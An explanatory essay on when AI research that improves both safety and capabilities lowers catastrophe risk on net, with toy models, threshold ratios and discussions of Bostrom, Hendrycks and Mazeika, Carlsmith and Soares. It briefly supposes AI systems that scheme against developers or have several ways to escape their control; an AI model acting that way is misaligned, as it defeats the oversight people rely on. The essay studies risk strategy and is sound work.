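# When research that advances both AI safety and AI capabilities lowers risk on net

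## Research that makes AI both safer and more capable

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs, without giving it correct answers to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's preferences. Some researchers count RLHF as safety work, because a model that follows its users' wishes is less likely to do things they would object to. But users also prefer a model that summarises accurately and writes code that runs, so training on their preferences tends to make the model better at those tasks too, as Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022).

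RLHF is an example of dual-effect research, which improves both the safety and the capabilities of AI systems. Capabilities are what a system can do across general tasks such as reasoning, planning, coding and prediction. Safety is a looser term, which Hendrycks and Mazeika divide into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden behaviour), systemic safety (reducing dangers in the society and institutions around the system) and alignment (building systems without dangerous goals or tendencies of their own, such as dishonesty or a drive to acquire power). A capability externality is an increase in capabilities that occurs as a side effect of work in any of these areas.

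People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether it helps to do research that makes AI both safer and more capable. Greater capability alone has a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if its goals are bad or someone misuses it. A project that improves both safety and capability therefore needs a closer look.

### What it means to lower risk on net

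A project lowers risk on net if the probability of catastrophe is lower than it would have been had the project not gone ahead. Written out, the quantity of interest is

ΔR = P(catastrophe, with the project) − P(catastrophe, without the project),

and the project lowers risk when ΔR is negative. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the probability without the project is 10%. The safety gain alone would take 0.3 percentage points off it and the capability gain alone would add 0.2. The result is 9.9%, so the project helps. If the capability gain added 0.4 points instead, the result would be 10.1% and the project would do harm, although the safety gain would be exactly as large as before.

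A project can lower risk compared with a world without it even if risk rises from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. Comparing two models on a safety test is not enough to show that a project lowered risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who starts with model A and could build either of two successors. Model B scores higher than A on a measure of safety and has the same general capabilities, while model C scores higher on both. B is clearly an improvement in safety, but C may not be, because its extra capability could help or harm and its safety score doesn't show which. The world without the project might also still have its results, since another group might have found the same method a few months later.

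Capability gains shorten timelines, meaning the time left until AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe exist. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that figure by about one percentage point. On those numbers, a project that brings such a system forward by a year lowers risk on net only if its safety gain reduces the risk by more than about one percentage point. McAleese called his estimates very uncertain. The steady decline is also a simplification, because he expected easy problems to run out, which would slow progress, and the number of researchers to grow, which would speed it up.

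The answer also depends on which catastrophes one counts. A safe superintelligent system could protect people from other dangers, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. McAleese found that the added risk from dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change is small. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he put it at about 0.003% a year, some 300 times less than the risk a year of alignment research would remove. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies pose a much larger risk, which Ord's estimates put at about 8% in total this century, compared with 10% for AI. Someone who counts only catastrophes caused by AI will see a shorter timeline as harmful. Counting every cause means weighing that harm against earlier protection from other dangers, which may even make a shorter timeline preferable.

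### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the policy now at the centre of this debate in his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*. He thought a ban could not stop a technology with large commercial potential from being developed somewhere, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. Under this policy, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines spread.

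Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that its early arrival would reduce the danger from nanotechnology by bringing defences sooner. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubted that many people would still classify it that way, and added that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. In 2002, many more people publicly feared nanotechnology than AI. By 2024 the reverse was true, and Nielsen wondered how much the prominence of a fear determines which technologies people regard as protective.

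Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the passage McAleese quotes, he says the technologies to slow are especially those that "raise the level of existential risk". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the risks of advanced AI, extended the idea to all intellectual progress, including philosophy. According to an essay written for Convergence Analysis, they also applied it to AI, arguing that progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones.

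In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the principle into advice for governments, funders and companies. Their model was clean energy, where public support sped up the development of technologies that could replace fossil fuels. Their summary of the paper separates technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying the risky technology, and substitutes deliver similar benefits at less risk. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), kept the approach under a new name.

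All of these proposals are about which technologies to favour over others. That works for a vaccine and a pathogen, because a funder can pay for the vaccine without paying for the pathogen. With RLHF, the safety gain and the capability gain can't be funded separately. It is a safety technology by Sandbrink and colleagues' definition, since it modifies the risky system itself, but the same modification makes the system more capable. The closest Bostrom came to guidance on such cases in his 2002 essay was to call developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective" unless responsible countries make them. Applying that remark requires knowing when a gain in safety equals a gain in capability, and he gave no way to compare the two. How large the safety gain must be relative to the capability gain is a separate problem.

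In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, examined in more detail when the policy can succeed. He found it most promising where the protective technology acts directly on the problem, and least promising where effects come in several stages or the technology is general-purpose, because the consequences are then hard to foresee and usually a mixture of good and bad. He nevertheless treated AI as a clear case, since powerful AI would probably bring disaster if it arrived before anyone knew how to make it safe. The two judgements are compatible, because it can be clear that alignment research overall should stay ahead of capabilities research, yet quite unclear whether a particular alignment project helps it do so, since AI is among the most general-purpose technologies.

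### How safety work raises capabilities

A safety project can raise capabilities by improving a system directly, by giving other researchers an idea or a tool, or by making a product easier to sell or release.

In the simplest case, work on a safety goal, such as making a model more truthful, directly improves its capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model gets more answers right, a calibrated one is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and an honest one does not assert what it represents as false. Accuracy is a general capability by almost anyone's definition, so a team that raises truthfulness by raising accuracy has made the model more capable, whatever the team's purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty. Similarly, they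 advise modeling lasting human values rather than users' preferences about tasks. Capabilities work can also improve safety. Pretraining, the broad initial training that makes models more accurate, also makes them more robust.

An idea or a tool can raise capabilities even if the project that produced it changes no system. Sandberg gives an example from outside AI. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors saw no significant military or economic value in the work, the censors let him publish it, and American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. A counterpart in AI might be interpretability, the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. An interpretability paper may change no existing model and still give a designer ideas for building a better one. A benchmark,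 a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule for comparing systems, can have a similar effect by giving many teams the same target.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal, then check whether it also improves correlates of general capability, such as image classification accuracy or Atari scores. This check works well for direct improvements, but it would have missed the capability gain from Ufimtsev's equations, because other people made that gain later, in a different country.

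Safety research can also make a model easier to release. A company may hold a model back because it leaks private data or gives dangerous instructions, and customers may refuse to buy it for the same reasons. If researchers fix these faults, the model reaches users sooner, and its revenue can pay for training the next one. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work will create a false perception of safety and so lead companies to deploy models earlier. They reply that many companies had no credible safety effort, and that the field should guard against a false sense of security in future. Their reply covers fixes that do not work, but a fix that works can also bring a release forward, and the model may have other faults that nobody has fixed. Many strategists made a similar argument about Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, one of Nielsen's examples. They thought that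 a country less vulnerable to retaliation would be more likely to strike first. But if the company would have released the model anyway, the fix makes users safer without bringing the release forward.

### Lowering risk, choosing work and publishing

A project can lower risk without being the best use of a researcher's time. If one year-long project would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and another by 0.05 (again, the figures are only illustrative), a researcher who can do only one should choose the second. Hendrycks and Mazeika choose among problems by considering their importance, tractability (how much progress more effort would bring) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on them).

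Whether a kind of research is a good use of a career and whether a given project raises risk are separate questions, and confusing them leads to bad arguments in both directions. Some researchers say that they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied now, that capabilities research is not neglected, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger systems and study those. This is persuasive as career advice, but weaker as a reason to think that a given project that advances both safety and capabilities raises risk. The crowding that makes capabilities work a poor career choice also makes its marginal harm smaller. If thousands of people are advancing capabilities, the few gains that spill over from one safety project may add little to what would have happened anyway.

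Whether to publish is a separate decision from whether to do the research. Researchers can keep a finished result to themselves, share it with a few laboratories, or release some or all of it to everyone. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom distinguishes openness about safety techniques from openness about capabilities, source code or data. He expects the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good but finds the longer-term effects complex. A project can be well worth doing even if its full results are not worth publishing. Conversely, a team that regrets starting a project might still do best to publish if the capability gain is already common knowledge and the safety gain is not.

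Sandberg describes the unilateralist's curse, which arises when a single actor can bring about consequences for everyone, for example by publishing a research result. If many well-meaning groups hold the same harmful result and each judges independently whether to release it, the chance that at least one wrongly releases it rises with the number of groups. The same effect helps beneficial projects, since only one funder has to recognise a project's value. A result that advances both safety and capabilities could be harmful or beneficial, depending on whether it lowers risk on net, and the groups may disagree about that.

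By 2026 the leading laboratories were talking about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that laboratories take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Anyone who wants to slow capabilities while safety research continues has to decide what to do with projects that advance both. OpenAI faced this problem directly by the end of September, when the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident of having additional safeguards. Researchers who build those safeguards therefore also help end the pause. Whether their work lowers risk depends on how much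 safer it makes the training that follows and on how long the pause would have lasted without it.

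## How large the safety gain must be

Weighing a project's safety gain against its capability gain requires knowing how much safety gain offsets a given capability gain. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* is a project proposal written while researchers were debating OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. It describes a rough consensus that safety researchers need not worry much about advancing capabilities, mainly because someone else would soon do the same work. Its author mostly agreed, but knew of no systematic study of the question and thought motivated reasoning and groupthink might explain the consensus.

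Hendrycks and Mazeika came closer to specifying how much safety gain is needed to offset a capability gain when they advised researchers to improve the "safety-capabilities ratio". They did not say how high the ratio must be, and suggested that more cautious researchers avoid capability side effects altogether. Neither work derives a threshold, but ordinary calculus is enough to find one.

### The general condition

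Let S be the safety stock, meaning the accumulated knowledge of how to make AI safe, and C the capability stock, meaning the accumulated capability of AI systems. Let R(S, C) be the probability of catastrophe, and assume that it falls as S rises and rises as C rises. The assumption about C is substantial, because it means that greater capability does more to raise the probability of catastrophe than to lower it.

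A small project adds dS to safety and dC to capability. The change in risk is then approximately

dR ≈ (∂R/∂S) dS + (∂R/∂C) dC,

where ∂R/∂S is the change in risk per extra unit of safety, a negative number, and ∂R/∂C is the change per extra unit of capability, a positive one. If the project adds some capability, risk falls when

dS/dC > (∂R/∂C) / |∂R/∂S|.

The right-hand side is the threshold ratio. Suppose one more unit of capability adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and one more unit of safety removes 0.4. The threshold is then 0.25, so a project must provide more than one unit of safety for every four of capability.

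If a project adds no capability, any useful safety gain is enough. If developers ignore safety research, extra safety knowledge does not change the risk, so no ratio is high enough. dS and dC measure changes relative to the world without the project, so results that others would soon have produced count for little.

A project with a higher ratio of safety to capability does not necessarily reduce risk more. With the sensitivities just given, a project that adds 0.01 units of safety and 0.02 of capability has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers risk by 0.002 percentage points. A project that adds 10 units of safety and 30 of capability has a ratio of 0.33 but lowers risk by 1 percentage point, assuming the sensitivities stay the same over such a large change.

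### Three models of risk

The condition gives a number only once R has a definite form. An invented example shows how much the choice of form matters. Suppose C counts the things AI systems can do, and half of these abilities are dangerous without a safeguard. S counts the safeguards, each of which covers one dangerous ability. At present C is 100 and S is 20, so 20 of the 50 dangerous abilities have a safeguard. Each year the field adds 20 abilities and 6 safeguards. A proposed project would add 4 abilities and 1 safeguard, so its ratio of added safeguards to added abilities is 0.25.

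In the ratio model, risk depends on S/C. The project lowers risk if (S + dS)/(C + dC) is greater than S/C, which simplifies to dS/dC > S/C. The threshold is therefore the current ratio, here 0.2, which the project exceeds. It raises the share of dangerous abilities that have a safeguard from 40% to about 40.4%. This model would suit a world with a fixed number of accidents, each involving a dangerous ability picked at random, since more of the accidents would then involve an ability that has a safeguard.

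In the difference model, risk depends on S − kC, where k is the amount of safety that each unit of capability requires. Half the abilities need a safeguard, so k is 0.5. The project changes S − kC by dS − k dC, which is positive only if dS/dC is greater than k. The project's ratio is 0.25, so it fails this test and leaves 31 dangerous abilities without a safeguard instead of 30. The number of unguarded abilities matters more than the unguarded share if an attacker can search for any one of them and use it.

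In the race model, the outcome depends on whether people learn to control very powerful AI before anyone builds AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument about which systems should come first fits this model. If S has to reach a goal S* and grows by s a year, it will take (S* − S)/s years. Capability will take (C* − C)/c years to reach its own goal. The project shortens the wait for safety by dS/s and the wait for dangerous capability by dC/c, so it improves safety's chances only if

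dS/s > dC/c, or equivalently dS/dC > s/c.

The threshold is the ratio of yearly safety progress to yearly capability progress, 6/20 or 0.3, and the project again falls below it. If the goals are 50 for safety and 200 for capability, both are five years away without the project. The project adds 2 months' worth of safety work but brings dangerous capability 2.4 months closer, so dangerous AI would arrive about 12 days before anyone knew how to control it.

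Nobody knows the real goals or the dates, so a 12-day shift would change the odds slightly and would probably not decide the race. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research changes the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the project would add about 0.03 percentage points.

### Weaknesses of the ratio model

Of the three models, the ratio model is the closest to Hendrycks and Mazeika's wording but the hardest to defend as a literal test. Its threshold is lowest when safety is furthest behind. If S were 5 instead of 20, a project with any ratio above 0.05 would pass.

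Even many projects that pass the test may also fail to make the world safe. A hundred projects like the one in the example would raise S to 120 and C to 500, for a ratio of 0.24, and no number of them could raise the ratio above 0.25. Meanwhile, the number of dangerous abilities without a safeguard would grow from 30 to 130. If a world is safe only when every dangerous ability has a safeguard, S/C must reach 0.5, which these projects can never achieve.

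The answer also changes with time. After five more years of ordinary progress, S would be 50 and C would be 200. S/C would then be 0.25, and the same project would no longer improve it. If the yearly rates stayed the same, S/C would keep approaching 0.3, the threshold in the race model.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a different standard, that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved by default. They illustrate it with anomaly detection, a system's ability to notice inputs unlike those it learned from. They plotted image-recognition models' anomaly detection performance against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and found that more accurate models tended to detect anomalies better. Since raising accuracy alone moves a model along this trend line, a method makes a distinct contribution to safety only if it lifts the model above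 the line.

For small changes, the slope of such a line acts as a threshold ratio, but it may be too low because it counts only the safety that comes as a by-product of capabilities work. In the invented example, suppose that 2 of the 6 safeguards added each year are such by-products and that safety researchers produce the other 4. The slope is then 2/20, or 0.1, and a project with a ratio of 0.25 is above it. The project still sets safety back in the race, where dedicated safety work also counts and the threshold is 6/20, or 0.3. A ratio above the slope is good evidence that a project does something for safety that ordinary capabilities research does not, but it does not establish that the project lowers risk.

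### Choosing the units

A rule that every project should deliver two units of safety for each unit of capability has no meaning until the units are defined. If researchers counted every safeguard as two half-safeguards, the project's ratio would double to 0.5 although the project itself had not changed. The thresholds in the three models would also double, so their conclusions would stay the same. The two-to-one threshold would not change, so almost any project could meet it if the units of safety were small enough.

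Percentage changes remove this problem. Multiplying both sides of the general condition by C/S gives

(dS/S) / (dC/C) > (C/S) × threshold ratio.

The right-hand side is also the percentage change in risk from 1% more capability, divided by the percentage fall in risk from 1% more safety. The example project increases safety by 5% and capability by 4%, so the left-hand side is 1.25. In the ratio model, the threshold in percentage terms is always 1, so safety must grow by a larger percentage than capability. In the difference model, it is kC/S, which is 2.5 here. In the race model, it is safety's yearly growth rate divided by capability's, or 30% / 20% = 1.5.

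A weakness of percentages is that they depend on where the scale starts. Suppose researchers decided that 10 older results also counted as safeguards. S would rise to 30, and one more safeguard would be an increase of only 3.3%, less than the 4% increase in capability, so the project would now fail the ratio test. How researchers classify old results should not determine whether a new project is worth doing, and in the race model it does not, provided the safety goal also rises by 10.

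Measuring the gains in months of progress avoids both difficulties. Dividing dS by s and dC by c gives the time the field would have needed to achieve each gain. The project's gains equal 2 months of safety progress and 2.4 months of capability progress, a ratio of 0.83 that doesn't depend on the size of the units or where the scales begin. A month of safety progress is worth exactly a month of capability progress only in the race model. The table shows the exchange rates for the other models.

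| | Original units | Percentage changes | Months of progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's ratio | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 | |
| Threshold in the ratio model | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Threshold in the difference model | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.67 | Fails |
| Threshold in the race model | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Fails |

How much progress a month represents depends on how fast the field is moving. If safety researchers doubled their output to 12 safeguards a year, one safeguard would be worth 1 month instead of 2, and the project would fail the race test by a wider margin. If capability progress reaches 40 units a year by the time dangerous AI is near, for reasons unrelated to earlier results, four extra units bring dangerous capability only 1.2 months nearer, and the project passes. But if progress speeds up because each advance makes the next one easier, an early gain also speeds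 up everything after it. In the simple case where yearly progress stays proportional to C, the four units still bring dangerous capability about 2.4 months nearer. So a forecast that progress will accelerate isn't enough to determine how much an early capability gain matters, because that also depends on the cause of the acceleration.

The size of a safety gain sometimes depends on the scale used to measure it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring reliability in "nines", so that a system that works 90% of the time has one nine and a system that works 99.99% of the time has four. A success probability p corresponds to −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Raising reliability from 90% to 95% adds 5 percentage points, and raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a point, but both add about 0.3 nines because both halve the chance of failure. They prefer this scale for existential risks, where a single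 failure is permanent. Under their simplified assumptions, each added nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average.

The choice of scale also affects which model applies. The logarithm of S/C is log S − log C, so a ratio on one scale is a difference on another. Anyone who claims that risk depends on the difference between safety and capability must therefore say how they measure both.

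### Carlsmith's safety range and capability frontier

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (March 2025) avoids much of the unit problem by measuring safety on the same scale as capability. He treats the power of AI systems as a single quantity that includes both what they can do and what people give them the means to do. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. The developer's safety range covers systems up to the most powerful one it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety is a matter of degree, but Carlsmith points out that the model works with any fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure.

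Three "security factors" determine how well this goes. Safety progress extends the safety range, risk evaluation tracks both that range and the capability frontier, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when necessary. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it by and the discipline to wait until the way is clear.

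Carlsmith uses diagrams and gives no equation, but his picture is easy to express in terms of the difference model. If each unit of capability requires k units of safety, the safety range extends to S/k. In the invented example, the range extends to 20/0.5, or 40, and the frontier is at 100. The project extends the range to 42 and advances the frontier to 104, so the gap between them grows from 60 to 62. On Carlsmith's scale the threshold ratio is 1, because a project helps only if it extends the safety range by more than it advances the frontier.

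The value of k depends on how hard the technical problem is. Carlsmith uses the term "problem profile" for the underlying facts that people cannot change, such as which kinds of training lead AI systems to scheme against their developers. He notes that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might put no upper limit on the safety range. For that person k is zero, and any project that adds to safety passes. Two researchers can therefore agree about a project's effects and still disagree about whether it lowers risk. If one thinks k is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.5, a project with a ratio of 0.25 lowers risk by the first estimate and raises it by the second.

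Averaging the two estimates of k can give the wrong threshold. Carlsmith calculates the overall chance of avoiding failure by multiplying the probability of each possible problem profile by the chance of success if that profile is the true one, then adding the results. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If it is 0.1, the safety range extends to 200, far above the frontier, and a small project makes almost no difference. Nearly all of the project's effect on risk then comes from the case where k is 0.5, assuming the outcome in that case is still uncertain. The threshold should therefore be close to 0.5, well above the average of 0.3.

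Capability restraint affects how much a discovery moves the frontier. If a developer would keep its systems inside the safety range whatever its researchers found, a discovery that makes stronger systems possible does not advance the frontier by itself. But a developer that deploys everything it can will advance the frontier as soon as it can use the discovery. Carlsmith discusses restraint itself in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote while working at Anthropic but not on its behalf.

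Developers also differ in what they adopt. Each has its own frontier and its own safety range, and Carlsmith warns that caution by one does not guarantee caution by another. Suppose one developer adopts both the safeguard and the new abilities from the example project, for a ratio of 0.25, while another adopts only the abilities, for a ratio of zero, which fails any positive threshold. If either developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, their average ratio is a poor measure of the danger. Conversely, if a laboratory keeps the capability gain to itself, other developers may adopt only the safeguard.

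### When capabilities help safety research

The models so far treat safety and capability as separate stocks, although progress in one may speed up the other. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps people build still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them extend the safety range, evaluate risks and exercise restraint. He wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to hold it back.

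John, a reader commenting on that essay, questioned treating the frontier and the safety range separately. He suggested using their average and their difference, possibly on a logarithmic scale. He wrote that separate lines would make sense if they were mostly independent or if most interventions affected only one of them, and he thought neither was true. Carlsmith replied that he found it natural to think of risk as rising with frontier capabilities and of safety as needing to keep up. John's alternative is more convenient for research that advances both, because the sign of the change in the difference determines whether a project helps. Separate lines are still useful for working out that change, since evidence about a project's safety gain and evidence about its capability gain usually come from different measurements.

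*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes an argument that would lower the threshold. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Some people who favour building AGI quickly say that alignment research depends on frontier capabilities. They argue that researchers need to study stronger systems, which are closer to the ones that would eventually be dangerous, because results from weaker systems may not carry over. Strong systems can also do alignment research themselves. If they are right, slowing capabilities would also slow alignment, and the delay would gain little.

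The general condition can take this into account. Suppose that each extra unit of capability leads to b units of additional safety progress before dangerous AI arrives, beyond the gain already counted in dS. The project's full contribution to safety is then dS + b dC, and the condition becomes

dS/dC > threshold ratio − b.

In the race model, if b were 0.1, the threshold would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 and the example project would pass. If b were greater than 0.3, the threshold would be negative, and even research that did nothing directly for safety would lower risk. The case for accelerating capabilities on safety grounds requires b to be that large.

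Only safety progress that arrives in time counts towards b. Faster capabilities research gives alignment researchers better systems to work with, but it also leaves them less time with each system, and some research takes calendar time however good the tools are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing and argue that it would make effective technical safety research less likely. Their conclusion is about nations racing to build AGI, where developers under pressure may give up safety for speed, so it does not show that b is small for a single project in a laboratory that is not racing.

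### Weighing risk against benefits

Economists usually ask a broader question, because they count the benefits of AI as well as the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) asks how much existential risk a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster economic growth after AI takes over the main decisions. It also asks how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. The paper compares futures with and without transformative AI, defined as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans.

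The same trade-off applies to a small project. Let L be the loss of welfare from a catastrophe and B the welfare gained from one more unit of capability if no catastrophe follows, with B small enough that the chance of losing it can be left out. The project raises expected welfare when

dS/dC > threshold ratio − B / (L × |∂R/∂S|).

The benefits of capability reduce the safety gain a project needs to be worthwhile, so a project can raise expected welfare while also raising the risk of catastrophe. The larger the loss from a catastrophe, the less these benefits reduce the required safety gain, and they hardly reduce it at all for someone who regards extinction as overwhelmingly worse than slower growth.

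Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even when it is low. If the risk cannot fall to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Their result can reverse only if people's wellbeing at any given time can grow without limit as they become richer, because the gains from extreme abundance may then outweigh the loss of the future. Even in that case, the planner would pay a large amount for safety. These findings support taking the risk threshold seriously as a guide to welfare, but they do not establish where that threshold lies.

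### Where the small-project condition fails

The general condition relies on the sensitivities staying roughly constant while the project has its effect, but a large project can change them. In that case, the project lowers risk if R(S + ΔS, C + ΔC) is less than R(S, C), where ΔS and ΔC are the full changes in S and C. There may be no single threshold ratio that always gives the same answer as this test.

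Projects are hardest to judge when risk jumps suddenly. Suppose, on Carlsmith's scale, that risk is negligible while the frontier is inside the safety range and high once it is outside. A project extends the range by 2 units and advances the frontier by 4. If the frontier starts 50 units inside the range, it ends 48 units inside and the project does almost no harm. If it starts 1 unit inside, it ends 1 unit outside and the project is disastrous, even though the ratio is the same. Judging projects only by the immediate change in risk can be just as misleading, because 25 of them would use up the whole 50-unit margin even though most would seem harmless at the time. The threshold ratio is the better guide here, since every one of these projects falls short of it.

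Safety gains can come in jumps too. If an AI system has ten ways to escape its developer's control and needs only one, blocking nine might leave the risk almost unchanged, while blocking the tenth could remove most of it. Judged separately, each of the first nine fixes has almost no effect on risk, so its threshold ratio is very high and even a small capability side effect would make it fail. A single project that blocked all ten could pass easily with the same total side effect. Reviewers who assess a research programme one paper at a time may therefore reject work that is worth doing as a whole.

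The condition also assumes that a project makes a one-off addition to S and C. Some projects, such as new research tools, change s and c instead, so their effects grow for as long as people use them. If a tool raised the yearly output of safeguards from 6 to 7 and of abilities from 20 to 22, its first-year gains would be 1 and 2, a ratio of 0.5. With the goals at 50 and 200, safety would take about 4.3 years instead of 5, and dangerous capability about 4.5, so safety would come first by roughly three months. If the safety goal were 110, safety would take about 12.9 years instead of 15, and dangerous capability would still take about 4.5. Safety would then come more than eight years after dangerous capability, with or without the tool. The number of months gained from a tool that changes the pace of research therefore depends heavily on the distance to the goals, whereas the number gained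 from a one-off addition does not.

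## Soares's 1,000 person-years: when a good ratio still raises risk

The ratio, difference and race models all treat safety knowledge as a single stock, so enough safety progress of any kind can offset a capability gain. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, rejected that assumption in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was answering researchers who say their work is good on net because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thought most such research does more harm than good.

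His reason was that alignment needs both parallel and serial work. Researchers can divide parallel work among themselves, so more people finish it sooner. Serial work takes a minimum amount of calendar time however many people join in, because each step depends on the one before it. Soares called the calendar time available for such work serial time, and he thought dual-effect research was using it up.

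### The toy model

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take 5 years each, so 180 people could finish them in 5 years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for 10 years, with 10% of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but adding more people won't finish any piece sooner.

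Suppose AGI is 26 years away, one year more than the serial work needs. A project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by 2 years. AGI arrives after 24 years, when each of the four serial pieces still needs another year. Soares called this result "a death sentence", even though the project did 90% of the alignment work and shortened the time to AGI by less than 8%.

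Soares said his real picture was more complicated, but he expected serial time to be a key resource. His clearest example of parallel work was a very large number of people studying the mind of an AI system with good tools for seeing inside it. His examples of serial work were developing a theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation, and searching for the right concepts for thinking about them. As a rule of thumb, he considered work more parallel the closer it was to observing how present systems behave. He placed much of the alignment research of 2022 somewhere in the middle.

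### Why no ratio is enough

Let P be the number of parallel person-years finished before AGI arrives, and T the number of years until it arrives. If the four serial researchers start now, alignment succeeds only when

P ≥ 900 and T ≥ 25.

A surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Once P is sure to reach 900, further parallel work has no effect on risk, but a capability gain still raises it. No finite ratio is then high enough to lower risk. The same is true when developers ignore safety research.

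The two-year acceleration causes alignment to fail only if others would have finished the parallel work anyway, which 180 people could do with 21 years to spare. If nobody else would have done that work, alignment would have failed after 26 years too, so the project makes no difference.

The result also depends on how far away AGI is. If it is 40 years off, losing 2 years does no damage, and the project may make alignment succeed by completing the parallel work. If it is 10 years off, there isn't enough time to finish the serial work with or without the project. The lost years change whether alignment succeeds only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now.

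Since nobody knows the date, a fairer test uses probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 45 years from now. The chance of having 25 years is then 50%, and a two-year acceleration lowers it to 45%. Let q be the chance that the parallel work is finished in time, and assume that it does not depend on the date. Alignment succeeds with probability 0.50q without the project and 0.45q′ with it, where q′ is the improved chance. The project lowers risk only if

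q′/q > 0.50/0.45 ≈ 1.11.

If q is 60%, the project has to raise it above about 67%, which is difficult but possible. If q is already above 90%, no project can raise it enough, because q′ cannot exceed 100%. So when the date is uncertain, Soares's strong conclusion holds only where the parallel work would very probably get done anyway. He believed that parallel work would not be the limiting factor, and that people who offer two units of alignment for one of capabilities are mostly adding parallel work while reducing the time left for serial work.

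### Researcher-years and calendar years

Soares imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to stop when AGI is very close. This researcher concedes that few calendar years may remain by then, but expects many more researcher-years because the danger will be obvious and alignment will attract talent and money.

Soares doubted that much time would remain at the brink. He expected other groups to make the same discoveries, the field to publish the critical insights before it learned to keep them secret, and excited people to persuade themselves that it was fine to go on. He also thought the plan would fail even if the talent and money came. He compared the missing ideas to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thought someone had to spend years working out in seclusion. In his reading of the history of science, fields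 often form around slightly wrong concepts that a new generation then has to replace. If alignment needed three such rounds, he thought five years would not be enough, however large the field became, and even 25 seemed fast to him.

One commenter on the note said that these examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering is much more parallel, as the speed of technical progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once someone has invented the framework, many engineers can work on it at once.

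This reply is stronger than the toy model, in which the two kinds of work happen at the same time. If the engineers have to wait for the framework, the whole task takes 25 years plus 5, or 30 in total, and an AGI 26 years away would already come too soon. People may also waste some of the parallel work they do in the meantime by organising it around the wrong concepts.

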